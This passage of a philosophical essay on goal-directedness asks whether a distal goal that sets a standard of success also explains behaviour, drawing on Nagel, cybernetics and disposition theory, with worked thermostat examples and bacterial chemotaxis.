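# What it means for a system to be goal-directed: goals as standards of success and goals as explanations

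## The question and the vocabulary it needs

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour tends toward some outcome and adjusts when something disturbs it. Examples include a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, a thermostat holding a room at twenty degrees, and a person hunting for lost keys. Philosophers and biologists have long disputed what more the word "goal" requires. They also disagree about what attributing a goal achieves. The attribution may supply a standard by which the behaviour succeeds or fails, and it may also explain the behaviour. It is easy to assume that an attribution that does one also does the other.

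In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) write that it is as legitimate to say that a cheetah's goal is to catch prey as to say that its goal is to produce offspring. The two goals operate at "very different timescales": a chase lasts a minute or so, while raising a litter takes more than a year. They hold that goals are always relative to a time horizon. They then consider only survival and reproduction, which is reasonable, since they mainly want to know which biological entities are candidates for having goals at all. But if both attributions are correct, it remains unclear what a biologist learns from each of them about why the cheetah has just swerved to the left.

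Catching this gazelle is a *local goal*, a near outcome that the cheetah is currently adjusting its behaviour to reach. Producing offspring is a *distal goal*, an outcome remote in time or in the order of means and ends, which nearer goals serve. Evolutionary biologists often arrange an animal's goals in this way. According to *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022), they treat the organism as if it were an agent whose overall goal is to survive and reproduce, and which pursues intermediate goals, such as finding food, attracting mates and raising young, for the sake of that overall goal. The labels are relative, because eating is remote for a cheetah creeping through the grass but near on the scale of its whole reproductive life.

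A "distal" goal is one that is remote in this order of means and ends. Psychologists of perception use the word in an unrelated sense. They call the gazelle itself the distal stimulus because it is at the far end of the chain of causes that leads to a pattern of light on the cheetah's retina. So the gazelle is a distal cause of what the cheetah sees and also the object of the cheetah's local goal.

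A *standard of success*, or norm, is whatever makes an outcome count as success, failure or error for a system, rather than just something that happened. When a gazelle escapes a cheetah, the cheetah has failed, but the grass they ran across has not, because no such standard applies to it. *Normativity* is the fact that such a standard applies to a system. The word has no moral sense here, so a cheetah that misses its prey has failed without doing anything morally wrong.

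*Functional organisation*, finally, is the arrangement of parts, signals and dependencies that produces a behaviour now. In the chase, it includes the eyes that follow the gazelle, the nervous system that converts what they see into commands to the muscles, and the limbs whose movement changes what the eyes see next. A full account of it would show why the cheetah turns when the gazelle does, how quickly it turns, and what would happen if dust got into its eyes.

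### Three questions behind one sentence

Someone who says of a cheetah that "it has this goal" may be answering any of three questions:

1. What counts as success for the system?
2. Why did the system come to have the build it has?
3. How does the system work now?

Even for a single chase, whether the cheetah has succeeded can depend on which goal we assign to it. If the goal is to catch prey, a chase that ends with a gazelle on the ground has succeeded. If the goal is to produce offspring, we can't tell yet, because the cheetah may lose the carcass to hyenas, or eat well for ten years and never breed. A chase that the cheetah breaks off fails by the first standard but can count as a success by the second, if carrying on would have broken its leg.

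The question about the cheetah's build needs a historical answer. Cheetahs have long legs and flexible spines, roughly, because ancestors with that sort of build caught more prey and left more descendants. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr called causes of this kind "ultimate" and distinguished them from "proximate" causes. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, illustrate the distinction with the question of why swallows fly south in winter. Some answers cite proximate causes, such as physiological cues, and others cite ultimate ones, such as the adaptive value of migration. An ultimate cause in Mayr's sense is different from a distal goal, though the two are easy to confuse because both have to do with reproduction and both sound remote. The ultimate cause of the cheetah's build is the past reproduction of its ancestors, whereas the cheetah's distal goal is its own future reproduction,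 which may never happen.

A sterile cheetah illustrates the separation between these questions. It has the same evolutionary history as its fertile sister, so the historical account of its build is the same. Measured against the goal of producing offspring, its life will be a failure. Yet it may well run down a gazelle exactly as its sister does, with the same tracking and the same timing of the final lunge, so that a physiologist would describe the two chases identically. The example shows only that knowing the answer to one of the questions is not enough to answer the others. Reproduction may still have a place in explaining the chase.

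Worker honeybees raise the same issue as the cheetah. They eat other workers' eggs, and an evolutionary biologist may say they do so because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha accepts this as a metaphor for the evolutionary explanation, but as an account of what is going on in the bee it would be false, because the bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. He writes that the bee is obeying its hormonal impulses and does not really want anything. The "goal" in such a sentence is the behaviour's evolutionary function, the advantage for which selection favoured it, and not its proximate cause.

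Okasha also discusses a case in which the goal and the function differ. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, while its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. He thought experiments with artificial lamps could establish the goal. Okasha thinks Wright has the biology slightly wrong and that the advantage is more likely to lie in avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton respond to light but benefit from something that tends to go along with it, so a biologist who knew only the benefit would look for the wrong sensor.

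Knowing a system's goal, even a local one, can leave open how the system works. *Portia* spiders, for example, hunt by making detours around obstacles, losing sight of the prey on the way. Okasha reports experiments which found that the spider picks its direction at each moment by a simple rule that depends on whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view. It does not plan its route, although it seems to survey the ground before setting off. The spider and the cheetah both have the goal of catching prey, but knowing this explains little about how either does it.

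### Why physics contains no failures

A complete physical description of a cheetah's failed chase would include every mass, force and chemical reaction. It would show two bodies drawing closer together and then moving apart, but not that anything had gone wrong. A boulder that rolls past a tree has not missed the tree, and the same equations of motion apply to the boulder and the cheetah.

Aristotle discussed a similar case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*. Warm air rises, cools, turns to water and falls as rain. The rain may feed the corn or spoil the harvest, but it doesn't fall for the sake of either, and either result is a coincidence. Aristotle considered whether the same could be said of teeth. An animal's front teeth grow sharp and its back teeth broad, which might just happen to suit biting and chewing, and an animal whose teeth grew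 otherwise would die. He replied that coincidence cannot explain so regular a connection between how teeth grow and what the animal needs. Teeth grow as they do *for* biting and chewing. If he is right, a crooked tooth has fallen short of a standard that doesn't apply to rain.

Modern scientists mostly explain nature as they explain rain, without appeal to purposes. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod held that the scientific attitude presupposes a "postulate of objectivity", that there is no plan or intention in the universe. Bourrat and Barron grant that goals and purposes are no part of modern physics and that a sceptic may always refuse them a place in scientific explanation. They add that biologists still have something peculiar to explain, because an organism typically maintains itself and reproduces, while a soup of the same lipids, proteins and nucleotides does neither.

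A description of a system's functional organisation is richer than a description of its particles, but it need not include a standard of success and failure. The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole, as the heart, by pumping, contributes to the delivery of oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) points out that if a hole in the wall between a heart's chambers leaves it moving too little blood to keep the animal alive, then on Cummins's analysis the heart lacks the function and so does not malfunction. Cummins accepts this, but many other philosophers require any theory of function to distinguish malfunction from mere absence of function, and real functions from lucky side effects (noses hold up spectacles, but that is not what noses are for). A theory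 that meets this requirement needs a standard of success, and a description of what the parts are now doing does not obviously provide one.

### Explaining by ends

A *teleological explanation* explains something by the end it serves. An example is answering "Why is she walking?" with "For her health." The wording "in order to" usually signals such an explanation, as in "the cheetah runs in order to eat". Aristotle called the end the final cause, "that for the sake of which" a thing is done, and he did not think it had to be an idea in somebody's mind. His model was the making of a bronze statue. The sculptor prepares a mould, melts the bronze and pours it, and each step makes sense only in view of the finished statue, whatever the sculptor believes or wants.

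An end comes after the behavior it is supposed to explain. A future meal cannot cause the cheetah's legs to move, and if the gazelle escapes, there is no meal. Okasha mentions a salmon that heads for its home stream even though the stream has dried up. Bourrat and Barron avoid the difficulty by treating the purpose as a shorthand. They call an explanation that cites a purpose "teleonomic" and contrast it with an "algorithmic" one, which goes through the mechanism step by step. An algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book with details of fluid flow, muscle contraction and nerves, while the teleonomic explanation is that the heart is for pumping blood. The shorthand often suggests hypotheses worth testing, but it can also mislead. Biologists once held that worker bees exist to serve their queen, and so overlooked the extent to which the workers collectively control her.

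Much of the history of teleology consists of attempts to keep the useful part of this way of talking. Aristotle placed the ends of living things inside the things themselves, where Plato had appealed to a divine craftsman. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* of 1790, described an organism as a whole whose parts produce one another. He held that people cannot help understanding organisms as purposive, but that this purposiveness comes from the limits of human thought. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection then explained the appearance of design without a designer. People already disagreed in his lifetime about whether this abolished teleology or rescued it. When the botanist Asa Gray praised him in 1874 for leaving "Morphology wedded to Teleology", Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" for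 end-directed systems, so that biologists could describe them without suggesting that ends cause things to happen. By then researchers in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, were proposing definitions of purpose in terms of feedback.

Dresow and Love point out that "teleology" has come to mean either a form of explanation or a phenomenon that calls for explanation, namely goal-directed behaviour. Pittendrigh wanted his new word to name only the phenomenon. Dresow and Love think the ambiguity does little harm in science because the context nearly always makes clear which sense an author intends, and they are probably right about working biologists. It does more harm when we ask what goals explain, because "The cheetah is after the gazelle" describes a pattern in the cheetah's movements but also seems to give the reason for them.

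### The claim and the charge against it

The claim at issue is that a distal goal such as survival or reproduction can determine what counts as success or failure for a system, but that this does not by itself explain how the system organises its behaviour from moment to moment.

The claim has no standard name, and its parts come from different literatures, chiefly philosophy of biology, philosophy of mind and cybernetics. Someone may accept one half and reject the other. A follower of Cummins could doubt that there is any standard of success for the distal goal to determine. Someone else could accept the standard but insist that survival, though remote, does explain the swerve to the left, because without it there would be no cheetah to give chase.

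A separate objection applies to all goals, near or remote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on biological teleology, some philosophers think goal-directed behaviour is something science should explain, not something it should use as an explanation. The charge of circularity goes further and claims that explaining a system's goal-directed behaviour by saying that the system has a goal only describes the behaviour again.

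## Defining goal-directedness by what a system does

From the 1940s onwards, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by how a system behaves, without using the idea of a goal in the definition. On such a definition, saying that a falcon or a heat-seeking missile has a goal describes a pattern in its movements, which anyone can check for by watching. The philosopher Matthew Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls these attempts "system-property" theories, a name he takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel.

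On these theories, a system's goal depends on the system as it is now. A missile's designers explain why it is built as it is, but their intentions do not give it its goal, and a missile that came together by accident could have the same goal. There is good reason to leave out the designers' intentions, because an intention is already directed at an end, and a definition that relied on intentions would explain one purposive notion by another.

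### Negative feedback

The first of these definitions came out of the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to that work. The paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), treats animals and machines alike, looking at what goes into an object and what comes out, and leaving its internal structure aside.

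They define purposeful behaviour by narrowing the class of behaviours. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, which excludes a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A roulette wheel is not purposeful, because it is designed to be random. Neither is a clock, because its hands are not moving towards any final position, though it serves a purpose for its owner. A gun is also excluded, because someone can fire it at random and any aim belongs to the person holding it. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful.

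The word "goal" still appears in that definition, and the three authors admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. They then defined *teleological* behaviour more exactly, as behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal corrects what the object does next. An amplifier that feeds back part of its output to strengthen its input does not qualify. Neither does a frog's strike at a fly, because it is over before a nerve signal could get from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. They still counted the strike as purposeful. The correction depends only on the present error, so no future event has to act on the present. They thought teleology had been discredited mainly because it seemed to imply backward causation.

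Feedback does not guarantee success. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, turn back too sharply, overshoot by more on the other side, and miss the light altogether. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compared such a machine to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth, but whose hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They plainly thought both the machine and the patient had a goal, although neither reached it.

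### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Philosophers then tried to describe the pattern more carefully. A system has *plasticity* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj credits the concept to a 1947 paper by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. This condition excludes outcomes that depend on one exact sequence of events, as when a row of dominoes rings a bell only if every domino is in place.

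*Persistence* means that the system compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and stays on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Nagel used this condition against Ernst Mayr, who had proposed that a process is goal-directed if a program controls it. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, according to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012). A program of sorts controls the reflex, but the leg kicks the same way whatever is in front of it.

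Nagel gave the fullest version of the theory in 1961, and Tugby sets it out in detail in *Teleology*. It concerns a system *S* that is in a state *G*, and whose parts make a causal difference to whether it is in *G*. A *primary variation* is a change in one of these parts that would take *S* out of *G* if the others stayed as they were. Nagel calls *S* "directively organized" towards *G* if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that *S* stays in *G* or returns to it. A further variable for the environment lets the definition cover changes from outside. The definition does not specify how the parts compensate. Because a system may be able to handle a wide or narrow range of variations, Nagel held that being directively organized is a matter of degree.

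Nagel added one more condition, which goes back to Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* of 1950. The variables must be independent, meaning that no law of nature makes the state of one part at a given moment determine the state of another at that moment. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that an engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam. If you disconnect the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, because the two vary together only when somebody has connected them. Nagel included this condition to exclude pendulums and balls in bowls, which would otherwise meet his definition.

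### A house in winter

A heater makes these conditions easier to see. Suppose that a house loses heat at 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and that a thermostat set to 20 °C controls a heater with a maximum output of 2 kilowatts. The room temperature is steady when the heater supplies heat as fast as the house loses it:

heat supplied = 100 × (temperature inside − temperature outside)

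At full power, the heater can keep the room 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 degrees warmer than the outside. So it can hold the room at 20 °C only when the outside temperature is at least 0 °C.

| Outside | Heat needed to hold 20 °C | What the heater does | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | none | stays off | 25 °C |
| 10 °C | 1,000 W | runs half the time | 20 °C |
| 5 °C | 1,500 W | runs three-quarters of the time | 20 °C |
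| 0 °C | 2,000 W | runs all the time | 20 °C |
| −5 °C | 2,500 W | runs all the time | 15 °C |

The heater shows persistence when the weather gets colder. If the temperature outside fell from 10 °C to 5 °C and the heater ran for no longer than before, the room would cool to 15 °C. Nagel calls this fall in the outside temperature a primary variation. The thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, so the room stays at 20 °C. The system can also work despite some damage to its own parts. If the heater has two 1-kilowatt elements and one burns out, the other can keep the room at 20 °C as long as it is at least 10 °C outside.

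It is also plastic. A room that starts at 12 °C warms up to 20 °C, and a room that starts at 26 °C cools down to 20 °C with the heater off, as long as the air outside is below 20 °C. The independence condition also holds. When it is 5 °C outside, the heater gives out 1,500 watts because of the thermostat, and no law of physics prevents it from giving out 500 instead.

The heater can keep the house at 20 °C only when the outside temperature is between 0 °C and 20 °C. Below that range it is too weak, and above it the heater has no way to cool the house. If someone opens a window and doubles the rate of heat loss, the lower limit rises to 10 °C. We can work out these limits from the heater's power and the rate of heat loss, without knowing what anyone wants the heater for.

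### A ball in a bowl

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl will end up at the bottom. If you push it, it rolls back, unless you push it over the rim. The rim limits the ball's range much as freezing weather limits the heater's. The ball seems both plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal.

A room whose heater runs at a steady 1 kilowatt, with no thermostat, behaves like the ball. It settles at ten degrees above the outside temperature, whatever temperature it starts at, and it recovers if someone leaves the door open for a minute. This happens because a warm room loses heat faster than a cool one, and no part of the house adjusts to bring it about. When the outside temperature falls from 10 °C to 5 °C, the room falls from 20 °C to 15 °C and stays there, just as the ball comes to rest at a different spot if you tilt the bowl. With a thermostat controlling the heater,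 the room stays at the same temperature when the weather changes.

That looks like a real difference, but it partly depends on how we describe the outcome. However you tilt the bowl, the ball ends up at the *lowest point*, and the heater without a thermostat always brings the room to *ten degrees above outdoors*. With a suitable description, even a very simple system can seem to compensate for changes around it. Ruling out such systems therefore depends mostly on Nagel's independence condition. It excludes the ball because, under the laws of motion, the ball's position in the bowl determines the force on it.

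However, Suppes explains that Nagel accepted that the variables need only be independent under the known laws of nature, so whether a system counts as goal-directed depends partly on the state of physics. Nagel had already noted in 1961 that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the distinction between what is goal-directed and what is not always has an objective basis.

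We could also exclude the ball by considering energy. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) contrasts a ball at rest in a pit, which is at a natural equilibrium, with a goal state that a system can reach and keep only by continually drawing on energy. Keeping a house warm takes continual energy, but this is true even if the heater has no thermostat, so the use of energy isn't enough. Requiring the system to supply the energy itself, as the 1943 paper does, excludes too much. That paper's own example of passive behaviour is the soaring flight of a bird, but a soaring hawk may well be following a rabbit. Similarly, a sailing boat gets its energy from the wind, yet the 2021 paper counts sailing as goal-directed because a boat can zigzag against the wind, while a leaf goes wherever the wind blows it.

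The remaining option is to count the ball as goal-directed. Tugby points out that anyone who treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree could say that the ball has it to a very low degree. Among those who take this option, he cites the biologist Daniel McShea, who explains goal-directedness by external fields. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have done much the same, since by 1950 they were counting a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed. This position is consistent, and I think it is harmless as long as "goal-directed" only names a pattern, but it implies that a great many ordinary equilibria in physics have goals.

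### A cat at an empty mousehole

In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The cat is surely after a mouse. But because there is no mouse, the cat does not reach one by any route, let alone several, and no signal from a mouse corrects its movements.

The philosopher Lowell Nissen later called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories, because on these theories we identify a goal by watching a system reach it. We could drop the requirement that the system succeeds, but then it is unclear which goal it has failed to reach. Crouching at a hole is consistent with waiting for a mouse and with waiting for a bird. Tugby raises the same difficulty about his baby son, who may sometimes have cried in the night while his parents slept through it. We can't tell whether he was crying for milk, a cuddle or someone to play with. Tugby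 also worries that the theory itself provides no answer, because if a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the pattern fits several goals equally well, nothing in the theory makes one of them the real goal.

Even a heater has this problem in a hard frost. When it is −5 °C outside, the heater runs without stopping and the room stays at 15 °C, whether the thermostat is set to 15, 18 or 20 °C. These settings would lead to different behaviour only if the weather warmed up. At 5 °C outside, the room would get warmer if the thermostat were set to 20 °C, but not if it were set to 15 °C.

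So the obvious fix is to define a goal by what a system *would* do. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse because the cat would chase and catch a mouse if one appeared. Philosophers call such a statement a counterfactual. Sommerhoff had already defined his main terms this way, and Tugby thinks it is the best option for anyone who wants to define goals without presupposing them.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to state

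Tugby then argues that the repair faces problems already familiar from the debate about dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that a thing has even when it is doing nothing. A glass can be fragile and never break. Philosophers long hoped to define dispositions by counterfactuals, so that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. From the 1990s, they found a series of counterexamples to such definitions.

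C. B. Martin imagined a live electric wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but if a conductor touched it, no current would flow. Martin called the device an "electro-fink". Suppose, in the same way, that the cat's owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The counterfactual is then false, even though the cat is waiting for a mouse. Nissen had published similar cases in 1981, more than a decade before Martin, including a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up when he saw how forbidding the lock looked.

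In 1997 David Lewis replied to Martin by adding the condition that the thing keeps the internal property underlying its disposition for as long as the process takes. The cat would catch the mouse if a mouse appeared and its relevant psychological and physical properties stayed the same. This deals with the salmon, but not with what philosophers call antidotes, which block the result from outside without changing the thing itself. A pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a critical mass, but boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation. Similarly, odd shadows might confuse a bird of prey so that it regularly misses, even though it remains as intent on its prey as ever.

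The counterfactual can also be true when the disposition is absent, in cases called mimics. Lewis's example was a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes such an irritating noise when struck that a man nearby would tear it apart. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would go and get a bowl of cream if someone set one down, but it doesn't follow that the cat has been crouching at the mousehole in order to get cream.

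One could try to rule out all such cases at once by saying that the cat would catch the mouse *if nothing got in the way*. Tugby asks what counts as getting in the way. A complete list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the catch, the statement becomes trivial, since it now amounts to saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something happened to stop it. In *Teleology*, Tugby considers the phrase "under ideal conditions" instead, and finds a hidden circle. Scheffler also described a dog that paws at the door of a cave, and suppose that the dog would stay inside if it felt bitter cold through the open door. To say that the cold makes conditions less than ideal, we must already know that the dog's goal was to get out. Each way of dealing with the counterexamples thus tends to make the definition trivial or circular. (The circle here is in the definition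 of a goal. Whether goals can explain anything is a separate question.)

Tugby thinks attempts at a counterfactual definition have gone badly enough to justify trying the reverse order of explanation, though he does not claim to have proved that no such definition can work. In the debate on dispositions, many philosophers came to think that dispositions are real and irreducible "powers" of things, and that these powers make the counterfactuals true. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a power of this kind, one that complex systems can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles. A power is for some particular result whether or not the result ever comes about, so a cat without a mouse presents no special difficulty. He grants that the view has its own problems, including how to deal with goals that nothing could achieve.

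I am not sure that powers help as much with the cat as this suggests. A cat asleep on a sofa has the power to catch mice, catch birds and lap up cream, and it keeps all these powers while it crouches at the hole. To identify the mouse as the cat's present goal, Tugby would need a more specific power that the cat has only while it is waiting. He would then have to explain what makes that power a power to catch mice, and calling it irreducible does not explain this.

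### What a reductionist can say in reply

I think the best reply is to stop requiring a counterfactual that holds without exception. Tugby mentions a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that a thing has a disposition if it would show the relevant response in a suitable *proportion* of the relevant cases. A cat distracted by a plate of salmon can then still be directed at catching the mouse, as long as it would go after the mouse often enough. Barbara Vetter objected that this may be trivial again, and it would be if "suitable" only meant "high enough for the disposition to be there". But someone who thinks that goal-directedness comes in degrees doesn't need a threshold. They can just state the range of conditions and the proportion of successes.

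We can say what counts as an obstacle for the heater without mentioning a goal. An obstacle to holding the room at 20 °C is anything that raises the heat loss at that temperature above 2,000 watts. This covers frost, open windows and obstacles that nobody has thought of yet. We can't do the same for the cat because we know much less about how cats work, but that is no reason to think the definition of goal-directedness is circular.

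The proportion does not help with the cream, since most cats would go for cream nearly every time. Here a reductionist should look at what the *present* crouching depends on. The cat would probably move if you moved the scratching noises to another hole, but it would stay where it was if you threw away the cream in the kitchen. Larry Wright had this kind of test in mind when he proposed using artificial lamps to find the goal of the plankton's movements. The test can show that the cat's goal is a mouse rather than a bowl of cream, but perhaps not that it is a mouse rather than a vole that makes the same noises.

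The reductionist then has to say there is no further fact about which of the two the cat is waiting for. Tugby would find this hard to accept, since he thinks there should be a definite answer even about a baby's unanswered crying. That answer seems tolerable to me for a cat, but quite wrong for a person hunting for her own keys rather than her neighbour's identical set. Some philosophers would add an internal representation of the goal to the account, though Tugby doubts that a thermostat can literally have one.

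### Direction without a standard

In the study of dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or pattern towards which a system evolves from a range of starting conditions, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Researchers in several fields have defined goals as attractors. Barandiaran and Rama, who draw on the same tradition, object in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (2025) that under this definition nothing can ever go wrong, because wherever the system ends up counts as its goal. Every organism ends up dead, so its main goal would be to die. They add that a real goal stops attracting an animal once the animal has achieved it, whereas a ball stays at the bottom of its bowl.

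This is decisive against anyone who identifies a goal with an end state, but it is less damaging to Nagel. Organisms reach death by many routes, but they do not persist towards it, because they do not compensate for things that delay it. If you feed a starving dog, for example, it doesn't try to keep starving. The same reply applies to the heater in the frost. The room ends up at 15 °C, but the heater's response to warmer weather shows that the system is directed towards 20 °C.

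Barandiaran and Rama keep attractors but make them temporary. They compare an agent's situation to a ball on an elastic blanket, where the ball's own movement changes the slopes that guide it. A goal is then a feature of the whole changing landscape, and it can guide a system that never achieves it, as when a bird migrates to a breeding ground that climate change has ruined. But this does not explain what makes an action an error. For that, they turn to the part an agent's activities play in maintaining its own organisation.

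Suppose the heater's sensor ages and reads three degrees too low, so that with the dial at 20 °C the room stays at 23 °C. The room returns to 23 °C from above and below, and stays there in any weather between 3 °C and 23 °C. By every definition in this tradition, the system is now directed towards 23 °C and is doing very well, but its owner would say it is broken. She might point to the dial, but we could equally say that the sensor is fine and the dial is mislabelled. The system's behaviour doesn't determine whether the sensor or the dial is wrong.

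Tugby discusses a similar case from the philosopher Douglas Ehring, in which a bird of prey systematically wounds its prey but hardly ever kills it. If we went only by its behaviour, we would say its goal is to wound. We resist saying so because we know how such birds live and what they need, and we don't learn that from the pattern of behaviour.

The pattern is real and useful for prediction. If you know that the room is directed towards 23 °C, you can predict its temperature tomorrow without a weather forecast, but you can't tell whether 23 °C is a mistake. Similarly, our bodies hold their temperature near 37 °C by shivering and sweating, and in a fever they hold it near 39 °C by the same means and just as firmly. To find out whether the fever is a malfunction or a useful defence, a doctor has to ask what it does for the patient.

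## How a distal goal can set a standard without explaining the behaviour

Suppose that the thermostat in the house with the 2-kilowatt heater hangs above a shelf, and that someone puts a lit candle on the shelf. The candle keeps the sensor six degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The dial is still at 20 °C, so the thermostat turns the heater off whenever the sensor reaches 20 °C, and by then the room has only reached 14 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, holding the room at 14 °C takes 100 × (14 − 5) = 900 watts, so the heater runs for 45 per cent of the time. It would have to run for 75 per cent of the time to keep the room at 20 °C. (These figures ignore the little heat that the candle adds to the room.)

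The people in the house are cold, but nothing in the heating system is broken. The sensor correctly registers the temperature of the air around it, and the switch and the heating elements work as they always have. An engineer who removed the thermostat and tested it would find no fault.

If the purpose of the system is to keep the house warm, the system is failing. But its purpose doesn't explain why the heater has just gone off. To explain that, we have to mention the candle and the temperature of the sensor. The heater comes back on if you blow out the candle, but it stays off while the sensor is warm, even if the baby's room gets dangerously cold.

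The case suggests an argument with four premises:

1. A standard of success can be stated without saying how anything meets it.
2. Systems with different organisations can meet the same standard.
3. Local behaviour often continues unchanged where it no longer serves the distal goal.
4. What explains a system's present organisation is whatever would have altered that organisation, had it been different.

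It follows that a distal goal may set the standard for a system and still not explain how the system is organised.

### Many ways to meet one standard

We can judge whether an animal has survived and reproduced without knowing how it found its mate or did anything else that helped. Similarly, if a tenancy agreement required a landlord to keep a house at 20 °C, a court could decide from thermometer readings whether he had done so, without knowing how the house was heated. Some other standards do specify the means, as when dancing a waltz requires particular steps.

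Living things meet the same standard in very different ways. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares a cheetah hunting a gazelle with an amoeba hunting other single-celled organisms called paramecia. The cheetah runs its prey down and tears it apart, while the amoeba follows chemical traces and engulfs its prey. White blood cells called neutrophils chase bacteria in much the same way as the amoeba, but to protect the body rather than to feed.

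Bodies of different builds can produce the same pattern of movement. In *Visualizing Flagella while Tracking Bacteria*, Turner, Ping and colleagues (2016) tracked several kinds of swimming bacteria, including unusually long cells and a mutant with fewer of the filaments that bacteria use to swim. The cells alternated between swimming and changing direction in nearly the same way whatever their shape, length or number of filaments, with exceptions such as cells from swarms, which rarely changed direction abruptly.

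These two premises do not support the conclusion on their own. An architect's brief can help explain why a house has three bedrooms, even though a hundred other designs would have satisfied it, because the architect read the brief and would have drawn a different house if the brief had been different. So the argument depends mainly on the other two premises. Fulda, following the philosopher James Woodward among others, treats an explanation as an answer to what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose we change whether a behaviour serves a distal goal, but keep the system and the signals that reach it the same. If the behaviour stays the same, the distal goal was not making the difference.

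The heater is a weak example in one respect. Fulda describes the goals of thermostats and guided missiles as derivative, because they come from a designer, whereas an organism's goals are its own. Perhaps the heater's purpose can set a standard without explaining its behaviour only because that purpose belongs to someone else. A bacterium is a better test, and biologists understand its search for food in unusual detail.

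### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, swims towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals, including several sugars and amino acids. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis and the chemicals attractants. Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that the cell swims by rotating about six thin, helical filaments. When their motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work against one another and the cell *tumbles*, hardly moving forward. It then starts a new run in a roughly random direction.

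In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured these movements with a microscope that automatically kept a single swimming cell in focus. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces one of their tracks, in which a normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) per second. A mutant that could not follow gradients made a single run in the 7.2 seconds they tracked it. BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium* quotes their conclusion that differences in behaviour, whether genetic or environmental, are mainly differences in the lengths of runs.

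The average run lasts about 1 second and the average tumble about 0.1 second. In a uniform solution, a run is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. If the average is 1 second, the chance that a run lasts longer than *t* seconds is e^(−*t*), so about one run in seven lasts longer than two seconds. The longest run in the track that Lecuit reproduces lasted 3.57 seconds.

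In a gradient, where the concentration gradually rises in one direction, runs that happen to take the cell up the gradient last longer, while runs that take it down do not. The cell never steers. Suppose, for simplicity, that it can only move straight up or straight down at 20 micrometres per second, and that its upward runs last 1.2 seconds on average and its downward runs 1 second. It then climbs 24 micrometres for every 20 it descends. Two tumbles add 0.2 seconds, so the whole cycle takes 2.4 seconds and the cell climbs about 1.7 micrometres per second on average.

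To do this, the cell has to respond to whether the concentration is rising. Comparing the concentrations at its two ends would be difficult. In another 1972 paper that Lecuit reproduces, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland calculated that these concentrations differ by only about one part in 10,000 in a gradient that bacteria respond to strongly. At a concentration bacteria are known to detect, a small volume of liquid near one end of the cell would contain about 60 molecules of attractant, and this number would vary by chance by about √60, or 13 per cent.

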